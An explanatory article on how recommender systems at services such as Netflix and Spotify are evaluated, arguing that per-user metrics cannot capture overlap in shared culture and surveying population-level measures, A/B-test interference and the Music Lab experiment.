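# Personalised recommender systems and their effects on shared culture

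## What recommender systems are built to optimise

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items from a catalogue for each user. Netflix uses one to fill its homepage, Spotify uses several to build playlists and suggest podcasts, and online bookshops use them to suggest what to buy next. Most of these systems use personalisation, choosing what to show a user based on data about that user's tastes and behaviour. The companies that run them judge them mainly by engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, plays, hours and days active. Critics object that these measures describe users one at a time, while films, songs and books are also shared by a population.

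### From behaviour to a ranked list

A recommender system works in a loop. The service records what each user plays, skips, rates or abandons. Engineers train a model on those records to score each item for each user, usually by estimating how likely the user is to play or like it. The service shows each user the highest-scoring items and records how the user responds, and the next version of the model learns from those responses.

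Systems with large catalogues score items in stages. At the music service described in *Gryphon* (2026), more than 15 programs proposed 10,000 tracks for each request, a preliminary ranker cut these to 3,000, and a final ranker ordered the remaining tracks. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a further layer at Netflix, where one algorithm picks and orders the rows of the homepage and others order the titles within each row.

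The classic way to compute the scores is collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's taste from the recorded tastes of other people. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes an early version built for Usenet, a worldwide collection of text discussion groups. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5. For each pair of readers, the program computed a correlation between -1 and 1 from the articles both had rated, then used these correlations as weights to predict missing ratings. In the paper's worked example, Ken's ratings correlate perfectly with Meg's (+1), negatively with Lee's, and not at all with Nan's (0). Meg likes a new article and Lee dislikes it, and both ratings raise Ken's predicted score. Newer methods still learn from what other users did, but they have replaced this arithmetic, first with matrix factorisation, which reduces the table of ratings to a few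 numbers per user and per item, and later with deep learning.

That dependence produces popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender to favour items that already have many interactions. A hit generates far more plays than an obscure film, so the recommender has little data for estimating who would enjoy the obscure film. Aridor and colleagues represent this in a simplified model where the recommender shows a hit when it cannot identify a user's best match. The loop can then strengthen the bias, because recommended items get more plays and are then recommended more often.

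### Scoring the list

Engineers first test a recommender offline, on past data. They hide part of each user's history, have the model rank items without it, and check the ranking against what the user really played. An item counts as relevant if it turns up in the hidden part. Precision is the share of the first *k* recommendations that are relevant:

$$\text{Precision@}k = \frac{\text{relevant items among the first } k}{k}$$

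Recall has the same numerator as precision, but its denominator is the number of relevant items in the whole catalogue. Suppose a user's hidden history holds three films and the recommender lists five, including two of those three. Precision is 2/5, or 0.40, and recall is 2/3, or 0.67.

Neither number depends on where in the five the two hits fall, although users look at the top of a list first. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) corrects for this. It gives each relevant item a weight that shrinks with its position *i*, adds up the weights, and divides by the total that a perfect ordering would earn:

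$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad \text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k \text{ of the perfect ordering}}$$

Here *rel* is 1 for a relevant item and 0 otherwise. Two lists for the same user show the difference:

| Position | Weight | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | relevant | – |
| 2 | 0.63 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | relevant | – |
| 4 | 0.43 | – | relevant |
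| 5 | 0.39 | – | relevant |
| **Sum of weights earned** | | **1.50** | **0.82** |

A perfect list would put all three films in the first three places and score 1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13. List A therefore has an NDCG of 1.50/2.13, or 0.70, and list B has 0.38, although both have the same precision. Scores like these, which engineers compute for each user and then average over users, are called per-user metrics.

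Resnick and colleagues noticed early on that offline tests are limited because people can only rate what they have read, and what they read depends on the recommender in use at the time. Under a different recommender, they might have read and liked other things. So services also measure live behaviour. The click-through rate is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the service showed it, so 30 clicks on 1,000 showings is 3%. Retention is the share of users who remain after a fixed period, such as the share of subscribers who have not cancelled after a month.

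To test whether a new version improves these numbers, a company runs an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a service and compares the results. Because assignment is random, a difference in the averages that is too large to be chance must come from the change. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes how Netflix combined offline experiments on members' past engagement with A/B tests aimed at retention and medium-term engagement. Platforms run such tests routinely, but outside researchers have restricted access to the results, as *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) points out.

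A subscription service earns money for as long as members stay, and a service that sells advertising earns more when sessions run longer. Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) argue in *Commonality in Recommender Systems* that precision, NDCG and click-through rate suit commercial settings well because they align with retention and subscriptions, and therefore with revenue.

### What services optimise in 2026

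Netflix's recommender currently optimises for engagement signals such as plays and members' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Aridor and colleagues, who were all Netflix employees during their study, describe these signals as proxies for long-term retention.

Music services report similar targets. In a two-week A/B test in May 2026, engineers at NetEase Cloud Music, a large Chinese service, judged a new model by play duration for songs and for podcasts, and by the share of displayed playlists that users added to their favourites. These measures rose by 1.0%, 1.6% and 3.0% respectively, according to *Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026). The service in *Gryphon* uses total listening time as its main engagement metric. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) compared two playlist models at Spotify over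 two weeks with millions of users. The new model raised streams by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and cut skips by 0.61%, although the two models had scored about the same on the usual offline metrics.

Some of these scores cover a longer period than others. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a system that Spotify deployed in March 2025, with a reward that "focuses on short-term engagement", and leaves long-term satisfaction to future work. Retention is measured over a longer period than clicks, but still for one subscriber at a time.

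Published papers probably give an incomplete picture of what companies track internally. But Aridor and colleagues, who studied how viewing spreads across Netflix's catalogue, say directly that the measures they derived for that study are not the core product metrics that Netflix optimises for.

### The argument that something is missing

Ferraro and colleagues, two computer scientists and two scholars of media and culture, made the fullest case that this way of judging recommenders leaves something out. Their reasoning comes down to four steps:

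1. Recommendations steer much of what people watch, hear and read.
2. The effects accumulate across people and over time.
3. The scores that guide the design of recommenders are about individuals.
4. So the scores can improve while shared culture changes, without anyone at the service noticing.

The usual evidence for the first step is a figure from Netflix. Aridor and colleagues attribute to recommendations about 80% of the 97 billion hours that members watched in the first half of 2026. The 80% comes from a 2015 article by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, so it is old, and a member who starts a series from the homepage might have searched for it anyway. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate how much engagement would fall under a cruder recommender: 12% if Netflix ranked titles by popularity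 and 4% if it went back to matrix factorisation. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the 80%, because they measure the change in how much people would watch, and people could watch nearly as much as before while watching quite different things.

Spotify's evidence on discovery comes from *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026), which tested a policy for leaving out Home-screen recommendations that make no difference. The policy cut the number of recommendations by about 7%, and consumption of the recommended content did not change significantly. The paper infers that roughly 93% of the original recommendations reached people who would not otherwise have found the content. This seems too generous, since showing that 7% were dispensable does not show that all the rest were needed. Still, the paper plausibly argues that listeners who do not closely follow an artist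 or podcaster have few other reliable ways to discover new releases of the kinds shown on that screen. The Netflix and Spotify figures together make the first step fairly secure for large streaming services, but they provide little evidence about books.

The second step has less evidence behind it. Ferraro and colleagues argue that recommendations shape individual taste in the short term. They also argue that the effect grows over the years into population-wide trends in taste and cultural knowledge, because services keep collecting data on choices they have already influenced. This feedback loop, described above, probably does something, but the typical experiment is far too short to measure an effect that builds over years. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) tracked how a change affected plays of new releases during a two-week test on YouTube Music, and it acknowledges that effects on retention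 or on the growth of listeners' repertoires would take longer to appear.

The third step holds for the scores that services use to choose between models, but not for everything that researchers can compute. Researchers also have metrics for diversity, novelty and fairness, though Ferraro and colleagues argue that these mostly focus on the individual too. Diversity metrics typically count the variety within one recommendation list, and novelty metrics count what is new to one user. Fairness metrics measure how much exposure different groups of creators get, or how well the system serves different groups of users. A service could do well on all of these without any two users encountering the same unfamiliar work. Other measures do cover the whole population. Pappalardo and colleagues, who reviewed 144 articles, separate the "systemic" outcomes of recommenders from individual ones because each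 shopper may buy a wider range of products while the range that all shoppers buy together shrinks.

The fourth step follows if the other three hold, but it only establishes that such a side effect is possible. This happened at Netflix, where the changes that Aridor and colleagues studied shifted viewing away from the biggest hits, although nobody had designed them to target titles by popularity. The argument does not establish whether such shifts are large or bad. Ferraro and colleagues think a service should at least measure them, and propose a metric called commonality to do so.

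### The Daily Me and the global village

The worry that recommender systems would fragment shared culture is as old as the technology. Resnick and colleagues ended their 1994 paper by asking whether the global village would "fracture into tribes". They argued that newsgroups, like newspapers and local television, gave people a shared history, which readers might lose if they saw only what a few like-minded people recommended. They also thought some fracture was desirable, since nobody could keep up with everything. A year later Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, imagined "The Daily Me", a newspaper assembled for a single reader. In the passage, which Elon University keeps in its database of early predictions about the internet, he also describes a more serendipitous "Daily Us" for Sunday afternoons and a knob for turning personalisation up or down. The legal scholar Cass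 Sunstein saw a danger in the Daily Me. Sunstein (2007), in *Republic.com 2.0*, a talk on his book of that name, connected it with collaborative filtering and worried mainly about politics. Sunstein (2018), in *#Republic*, also counted a film like *Star Wars* among the common experiences that act as "social glue". The activist Eli Pariser gave the fear its best-known name, the filter bubble. In an extract from his book, which the magazine Outlook Business published as *Cause for Concern*, he writes that "you're alone" in a filter bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers who share your frame of reference.

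In an early reply to Sunstein, *Shaking Hands*, Schudson argued that common experience also comes from everyday life, where it may even be growing. Another early work, *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, used data to examine Resnick's question and found that personalisation did not appear to be fragmenting the users in that study. Sunstein says that his central claims are about ideals and are not empirical.

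### Two opposite fears

Overlap is the extent to which two users have been shown or have consumed the same items. People who worry about tribes and filter bubbles are worried about fragmentation, a fall in overlap. Others complain that recommenders make everyone watch and hear the same things, which is homogenisation, a rise in overlap. Personalisation would be the likely cause of fragmentation, and popularity bias the likely cause of homogenisation. Real recommenders have both, so theory alone cannot show whether a given service raises or lowers overlap. Overlap cannot rise and fall at once for the same people and the same items, but it can rise at one level and fall at another, for instance if listeners converge on a few genres while sharing fewer songs within them.

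Overlap is also separate from individual diversity, which is how varied one person's consumption is. Someone who plays jazz, metal and opera has varied tastes whether a million others play the same records or nobody does. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) measure the two separately, using a computer simulation in which each item's genre is a point on a line. They measure how far the average genre of a user's consumption differs between users, and how widely each user's items are spread around that user's own average. They argue that earlier studies treated homogenisation and filter bubbles as a simple trade-off because those studies did not separate the two quantities.

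Precision, NDCG and retention do not measure how much recommendations overlap between subscribers. If every subscriber loved the same ten albums, a service that recommended those albums to everyone would have perfect precision. A service would also have perfect precision if each subscriber loved ten albums that no other subscriber had heard, and it recommended the right ten to each.

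## Why an average over users cannot show what users share

Per-user metrics cannot detect overlap because they all have the same form, an average of separate scores:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} f(L_u, H_u)$$

Here *n* is the number of users, *L* is the list that user *u* receives, *H* is the hidden part of that user's history, and *f* is a score such as precision or NDCG. The sum is separable, meaning that each term contains only one user's list. If the recommender replaces that list with another that scores equally well, the average stays the same, however much the new list overlaps with other users' lists.

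Collaborative filtering uses other people's data to produce each list, but once the list exists, its score depends only on the person who receives it.

### Four users and five titles

Suppose four users all like title X, and each also likes a private title that the other three have never heard of. The service can recommend one title to each user. System 1 recommends X to everyone, and System 2 recommends each user's private title. A mixed system recommends X to two users and recommends the other two their private titles.

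| | System 1 (X for everyone) | Mixed | System 2 (private titles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs of users with the same title | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| HHI | 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Every user likes what they get, so precision is 1 in all three columns. Recall is 0.5 in all three, because each user gets one of the two titles they like. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares of all items. Economists use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. In System 1, X has all the recommendations, so the HHI is 1² = 1. In System 2, four titles have a quarter each, so it is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25.

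Each user has two perfect lists, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to serve the four users with perfect precision, and all 16 get the same score. Longer lists allow far more possibilities. A listener who would enjoy 50 albums and receives ten recommendations has about ten billion perfect lists.

Exact ties are rare, but near ties have almost the same effect. Suppose a model estimates that each of the four users has a 91% chance of playing X and a 90% chance of playing their private title. It recommends X to all four. If engineers retrain the model and the estimate for private titles rises to 92%, it recommends each user their private title instead. The four users then have no recommendations in common, while expected precision has risen by one percentage point.

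Per-user metrics do limit the possible overlap when users' tastes leave little choice of what to recommend. If the four users had no liked title in common, every system with perfect precision would produce zero overlap. The argument therefore matters most when people would be about equally happy with many different things. This is probably common with songs, films and television, because most people would enjoy far more of them than they will have time for.

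### Varied users in a uniform population

Averaging users' individual diversity scores doesn't solve the problem, because individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an imagined platform that has four users and four items, A to D. At first, each user consumes a different item. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Each person now consumes two items instead of one, but the population as a whole has gone from four items to two. The HHI, a measure of concentration, doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, and any two users, who previously had no items in common, now share both.

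A common measure of individual diversity is Shannon entropy:

$$E_u = -\sum_{c} s_{cu} \ln s_{cu}$$

where *s* is the share of user *u*'s plays that fall in category *c*. Entropy is 0 for someone who sticks to one category, and it rises as plays spread more evenly over more categories. If each item counts as its own category, average entropy in this example rises from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. It would have risen by exactly as much if the four users had moved to (AE), (BF), (CG) and (DH), with no two people sharing anything.

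Conversely, if everyone starts with A and B and each user narrows to a different item, individual diversity falls while aggregate diversity rises. Holtz and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment with podcasts.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019) note in *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* that recommending the same five distinct items to everyone produces high individual diversity but low aggregate diversity. Yin, Fang and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation*, and add that the two kinds of diversity need not be correlated. Both papers concentrate on individual diversity, which Wu and colleagues say has attracted much more research.

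A diversity score can mislead even as a description of individuals. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of recommendations using listening histories from the music site Last.fm. They measured how evenly each listener's plays were spread across the items in their history. This evenness improved under one recommender, but the listeners had mostly redistributed their attention among things they already played. The researchers warn against reading the improvement as exploration.

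### Fairness to users and fairness to creators

Measures of fairness to users can't show what users share either, because engineers calculate them from per-user scores. Systems 1 and 2 give each user the same precision, so any calculation that uses only those four numbers gives the same result for both systems, whether it takes the mean, the lowest score or the difference between two groups.

Fairness to creators can work differently, because researchers often measure it by adding up each item's exposure across all users. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) explains that this makes users' rankings depend on one another. Assessing fairness within each ranking is easier, because engineers can solve the problem separately for each user, but the result can be worse. In the paper's example, which is much like System 2, each user gets a different favourite item. Every item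 receives the same total exposure, but within each ranking one item gets all the exposure. Forcing equality into each ranking would make users worse off without making total exposure any more equal.

Equal exposure is also different from shared experience. System 2 treats the four private titles equally and leaves the users with nothing in common.

### Measures that pool or compare users

Several measures do use all users' lists together. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them side by side to simulated shoppers.

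**Catalogue coverage** is the share of the catalogue that reaches at least one user:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{u} L_u\right|}{|I|}$$

The numerator counts the distinct titles across all the lists, and *I* is the catalogue. System 1 covers one title out of five (0.2) and System 2 covers four (0.8). Yang and colleagues note that coverage does not measure how unevenly exposure is spread across titles. A service that showed one blockbuster to a million people and every other title to one person each would still have a coverage of 1.

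**The Gini coefficient** measures this unevenness. Economists mostly use it for incomes. For recommenders, titles take the place of people, and plays or recommendations take the place of money:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2N^2\bar{x}}$$

Here *x* is the number of plays or recommendations that a title gets, *x̄* is the average over titles, and *N* is the number of titles in the catalogue. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives the range as 0 to 1, where 0 means equal exposure for every item. System 1 has a Gini of 0.8, the highest possible with five titles, and System 2 has 0.2. But the result depends heavily on the size of the catalogue. If the service in System 2 adds 95 titles that nobody plays, its Gini rises to 0.96, although nothing has changed for any user.

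**The HHI** avoids this problem because a title with no plays adds nothing to the sum:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_{i} q_i^2$$

where *q* is a title's share of all plays. The HHI also has a simple interpretation. Draw one play at random from all the plays on the service. The chance that it is of title *i* is *q*. Draw a second play the same way, and the chance that both are of title *i* is *q* × *q*. Adding this up over all titles gives the chance that the two plays are of the same title, whichever title that is. If three songs have 50%, 30% and 20% of plays, the chance is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

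This also explains why System 2 has an HHI of 0.25 even though its users share nothing. With only four recommendations in total, the second draw picks the very same recommendation as the first a quarter of the time. This effect is negligible on a service with millions of plays.

A bigger problem is that two plays of the same song may come from the same person. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore count plays and distinct listeners separately. When simulated Last.fm users always followed recommendations, existing fans played the most popular tracks more often, but those tracks gained almost no new listeners. So a rise in the HHI of plays may reflect repeat listening rather than a larger common audience. Counting each person only once per title when calculating the HHI avoids this.

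If every user's list has *k* different titles, the HHI of the recommendations also determines how many titles two users have in common on average:

$$\text{average titles in common} = \frac{n k^2\,\text{HHI} - k}{n-1} \approx k^2\,\text{HHI} \text{ when } n \text{ is large}$$

If each user has a list of ten titles and the HHI is 0.01, two users share about one title on average. The HHI does not show which users share titles with each other.

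**Pairwise Jaccard overlap** starts from the individual pairs. For two users, the Jaccard index is the number of titles on both lists divided by the number of titles on either:

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|L_u \cap L_v|}{|L_u \cup L_v|}$$

Two lists of five titles score 0.11 if they share one title and 0.25 if they share two. Researchers average this over all pairs of users, and the average can conceal the pattern. Suppose four users get two titles each, in one of two arrangements:

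| | Two camps | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | A, B | A, B |
| User 2 | A, B | B, C |
| User 3 | C, D | C, D |
| User 4 | C, D | D, A |
| **Coverage of A–D** | 1 | 1 |
| **Gini** | 0 | 0 |
| **HHI** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Average Jaccard** | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Each title goes to two people in both arrangements, so coverage, Gini and HHI are identical. The average Jaccard index is higher for the two camps, even though the camps share no titles. Anyone worried about a population splitting into tribes would draw the wrong conclusion from that average. Looking at the individual pair scores would help, since every pair in the camps scores either 1 or 0. Another option is to compare exposure between groups. *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* (2022) proposes a criterion under which every item gets even exposure across user groups, but engineers can only apply it if they already know which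 groups to compare.

The Jaccard index also falls when people consume different amounts. If one person has seen 1,000 films, including all ten that a friend has seen, their index is only 0.01. Large catalogues lower it too. Barlacchi and colleagues found much less similarity among Last.fm listeners than among Amazon shoppers, and attributed this to Last.fm's larger and more fragmented set of items. A Jaccard average is therefore most useful for comparing two recommenders on the same users and the same catalogue.

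**The Fragmentation score** comes from research on news recommenders and takes account of order as well. Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed it in *Recommenders with a mission* (2020). It builds on rank-biased overlap, which compares the top of two lists first and then works downwards:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-s)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} s^{d-1} A_d \qquad \text{Fragmentation} = 1 - \text{RBO}$$

*A* is the share of titles that the two lists have in common among their first *d* places, and *s*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. The score for a whole service is the average over all pairs of users, and it ranges from 0 when all lists are identical to 1 when no two lists share a title.

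Two lists of three titles that share one title have a Jaccard index of 0.2, wherever that title appears. With *s* = 0.5, and the sum cut off after three places and rescaled so that identical lists still score 0, Fragmentation is 0.24 if the shared title is first on both lists and 0.95 if it is last on both. Weighting the top places more heavily makes sense for a homepage, where many people never get past the first few titles, but the result depends on *s*, which the researcher picks.

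Comparing every user with every other also takes a lot of computation. A service with a million users has about 500 billion pairs, so *Recommenders with a mission* suggests sampling. The result depends on what counts as the same item. Two people may read different articles about the same event, so the paper first groups articles into story chains. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023) is about how to do that grouping well. A similar question arises with music, where two people who play different songs by the same singer share an artist but no song.

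Researchers can apply these measures to either recommendations or consumption, and the results may differ. For example, a service might show everyone the same 20 films, but users might pick different ones. Yang and colleagues measured the recommended lists before their simulated shoppers chose anything, while Barlacchi and colleagues measured what people consumed.

None of the five measures depends on which titles people share. If a Hollywood blockbuster and a local documentary traded places throughout the data, every score would stay the same. This is one reason Ferraro and colleagues designed commonality around categories of content that human editors choose.

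### Adding a term for the population

If the objective lacks a population measure, engineers can add one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} f(L_u, H_u) + \beta\,P(L_1, \dots, L_n)$$

*P* is a measure such as average Jaccard overlap, and *β* is its weight. This reply is correct but incomplete. *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* uses objectives of this kind, trading average user utility against unequal exposure with a weight also called *β*. Services already pursue goals besides the user's enjoyment. *De-centering the (Traditional) user* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) cites a Spotify help page where the company says that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence recommendations in some cases.

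However, someone has to decide whether *β* should be positive or negative. For news, *Recommenders with a mission* bases this choice on four models of democracy. Fragmentation should be low under the participatory and deliberative models, where a common public sphere is important. It should also be low under the critical model, where the goal is to draw everyone's attention to imbalances of power. Under the liberal model, people can specialise in what interests them, so Fragmentation should be higher. The same score can therefore count as a success under one model and a failure under another. *D-RDW* (2025) ranks news recommenders against chosen target values, and its target for the Gini is not the conventional 0.

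Someone also has to choose the size of *β*. Suppose each of the four users in the first example gets a satisfaction of 1 from their private title and 0.8 from X, and *P* is average overlap. System 2 then scores 1 + 0 and System 1 scores 0.8 + *β*, so System 1 scores higher if *β* is above 0.2. More data on how much the users enjoy each title would make the 1 and 0.8 more accurate, but it wouldn't show whether *β* should be 0.1 or 0.3. That depends on how much individual satisfaction is worth giving up for overlap.

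Small disagreements about the weight can have large effects. In this example, the best choice switches from giving X to nobody to giving it to everybody as *β* passes 0.2, and giving it to only some users is never best. Giving X to a single user lowers that user's satisfaction and leaves overlap at zero, because nobody else has X, so the benefit appears only when several users get it.

Burke and colleagues describe several alternatives to a fixed weight. A service can turn one measure into a constraint, for instance by maximising precision while keeping overlap above a minimum. It can compare systems with the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without doing worse on another. Or it can ask experts which of two sets of results they prefer and train a model on their answers. These methods may make the choice easier to discuss, but people still have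 to pick the minimum or the experts. The frontier does not decide between Systems 1 and 2 in the example above, because both are on it.

A service can sometimes find the right balance between two goals by experiment, because both affect a single quantity. Burke and colleagues describe a simulated recommender that weighs relevance against profit by recommending the most profitable items above a certain predicted rating. A low threshold lets in more profitable items, but users reject more of them, and profit peaks at a threshold of 4.5. Overlap has no agreed monetary value, so a service cannot make a similar calculation for it. A company could estimate how overlap affects retention, but then it would value shared culture only to the extent that it keeps subscribers. Ferraro and colleagues observe that even diversity metrics regularly have to be justified in this way.

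These difficulties don't justify leaving out the population term, because omitting it sets *β* to 0, which is also a choice of weight.

### How far practice has moved

Burke and colleagues say research has focused almost exclusively on the person who receives the recommendations. They advocate multistakeholder evaluation, which assesses the quality of recommendations across several groups that a recommender affects. Their music example includes songwriters, record labels, the streaming service, listeners and concert venues. Evaluators identify the groups, ask what each one values, choose metrics and check with each group that the metrics fit its goals. If necessary, they then combine the metrics into one.

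This approach is broader, but it doesn't necessarily capture what users share, because a label's revenue and a listener's enjoyment are still scores for separate parties. The paper mentions community and cultural enrichment as values that a music service might support, but its table of goals for the music example has no entry for the listening public as a whole.

Companies may also find the approach hard to follow. Burke and colleagues cite research which found that industry practitioners working on fairness mostly had little leeway to consult widely, even when they thought it would be valuable. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) calls it urgent to consider who helps set social objectives for recommenders and evaluate systems against them.

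Published evaluations of recommenders remain narrow. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) cites a review of papers from 2017 to 2022 that were specifically about evaluating recommenders. Of those papers, 32% used a single metric and more than 70% used three or fewer. Said and colleagues think standard practice has changed little since.

Lack of software is probably no longer the main obstacle. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) describes a framework that calculates both the Gini coefficient and a version of the Fragmentation score. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) examined 50 papers from the reproducibility track of RecSys, the field's specialist conference, between 2020 and 2025. The papers used 62 different metrics. NDCG and recall appeared together in 19 of them, and NDCG and the Gini coefficient in three. Measures of diversity and fairness appeared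 "only sporadically". Papers in this track often repeat earlier experiments and may keep the original metrics for comparison, so they could lag behind the rest of the field. However, the survey finds that they largely mirror the field's established methods.

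## What experiments on individual users leave out

Even if a streaming service reported overlap after every A/B test, alongside plays and retention, the result could be wrong because the two groups are not separate populations. Their members see the same charts, talk to each other and choose from the same catalogue. Both versions of the recommender also often learn from everyone's data.

### Interference

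When analysts read the difference between two groups as the effect of a launch, they assume there is no interference, meaning that no user's outcome depends on which version other users get. This is part of what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Pappalardo and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail for recommenders, because users in the control group are never isolated from the choices of treated users.

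Let *Y* be a user's outcome, which depends on the version that user has (1 for new, 0 for old) and on the versions that everyone else has. The company wants to know the effect of a full launch, but the test estimates something else:

$$\tau_{\text{launch}} = \overline{Y(1, \text{all new})} - \overline{Y(0, \text{all old})} \qquad \tau_{\text{test}} = \overline{Y(1, \text{mixed})} - \overline{Y(0, \text{mixed})}$$

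*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) defines the bias as the second quantity minus the first. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, think it usually favours the version already in use.

Suppose that, because of word of mouth, a person's chance of watching a show is a starting chance plus half the share of all users who watch it. The starting chance is 10% with the old recommender and 30% with the new one.

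| | Viewing with old version | Viewing with new version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the old version | 20% | – | – |
| 1% of users have the new version | 20.2% | 40.2% | 20 points |
| 50% of users have the new version | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Everyone has the new version | – | 60% | – |

A full launch raises viewing by 40 points, but a test of any size measures an increase of only 20. Word of mouth reaches both groups equally, so it cancels out when analysts subtract one group's viewing from the other's. A larger test makes the estimate more precise but no closer to 40. In the 50% test, the measured effect on overlap is also half the true effect. The chance that two users in the same group have both watched the show is 25% with the new version and 9% with the old, a gap of 16 points. A launch would raise that chance by 32 points, from 4% to 36%.

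### Two algorithms that learn from the same data

Groups can also affect each other without any contact between users. When two algorithms in a test train on shared data, each one's performance depends partly on data the other generated. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

Brennan and colleagues looked for effects on users whose recommender had not changed, using a test on a large platform with millions of users that randomly assigned whole countries to the old or new version. The new version recommended more recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old version, engagement with recent content was higher where people's consumption overlapped more with that of countries that got the new one. The likely reason is that users of the new version tried new items, the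 shared data showed which ones were good, and the old algorithm began to recommend them too. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous. People in similar countries may simply have heard about the same things.

In a simulation of 100 users and 1,000 items, an ordinary test overestimated how often users would take up items under an algorithm, by nearly ten times in the worst cases.

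When two algorithms share data during an experiment, the estimated difference between them can be inaccurate, and the worse algorithm can even appear better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved this in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* for bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far. If a good song does badly in its first few plays, the greedy algorithm may never try it again, and its losses then grow in proportion to time. But if it shares data with an algorithm that keeps exploring, it learns from the other algorithm's plays that the song is good, and its total losses stay below a constant. The exploring algorithm still incurs losses from trying bad songs, so the greedy one looks better in the test, although it would do much worse alone. Sharing data does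 not reverse the ranking when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much.

An ordinary test underestimates the benefit of exploration, which means recommending works the system has little data on. Only users of the exploring version receive its failed recommendations, but both versions use what it discovers. This is a problem for new and unfamiliar works, which depend on exploration.

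### Music Lab and its parallel worlds

One way to avoid interference is to give each version its own population. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* with a website called Music Lab, which offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults in the United States.

The site assigned 20% of participants at random to an independent condition and 10% to each of eight "worlds". Everyone got a menu of the same songs. Participants clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it. People in the independent condition saw only the names of the bands and songs. People in the worlds also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and nobody could see the counts from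 another world.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. From October to December 2004, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the download counts were the only sign of popularity. From December 2004 to March 2005, the songs in each world appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of the songs' download shares. In both experiments it was higher in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and it was higher with the ranked column than with the grid. To measure unpredictability, they compared each song's share of downloads, *m*, between every pair of worlds and averaged the differences:

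$$U = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\;\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}|m_{ij} - m_{ik}|$$

Eight worlds make 28 pairs. If a song had 10% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, that pair would contribute a difference of 8 percentage points. The baseline came from splitting the independent participants into random halves 1,000 times and comparing the halves. The worlds differed from each other more than the halves did, and the differences were larger with the ranked column. Songs that were popular in the independent condition rarely did badly in the worlds, and unpopular ones rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

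The finding also held when inequality was measured with the HHI. Downloads were more concentrated in the worlds than in the independent condition, so two downloads from the same world were more likely to be of the same song. Seeing other people's choices therefore increased overlap and made the songs people had in common depend partly on chance. An ordinary A/B test could not have revealed the role of chance. With a single world, the researchers would have seen only one set of hits and could not have known that the same songs and the same kind of audience could produce a different set.

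Music Lab tested popularity counts, not personalised recommendations, so it is more useful here as a model of how to design an experiment than as evidence about Netflix or Spotify. The comparison between the two menus is also weaker than the comparisons within each experiment, because the share of women rose from 36% to 74% between experiments and the ranked column put popular songs where people look first, which could raise downloads even if nobody cared about the counts. The median participant played just one song. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have marketing, critics and media attention.

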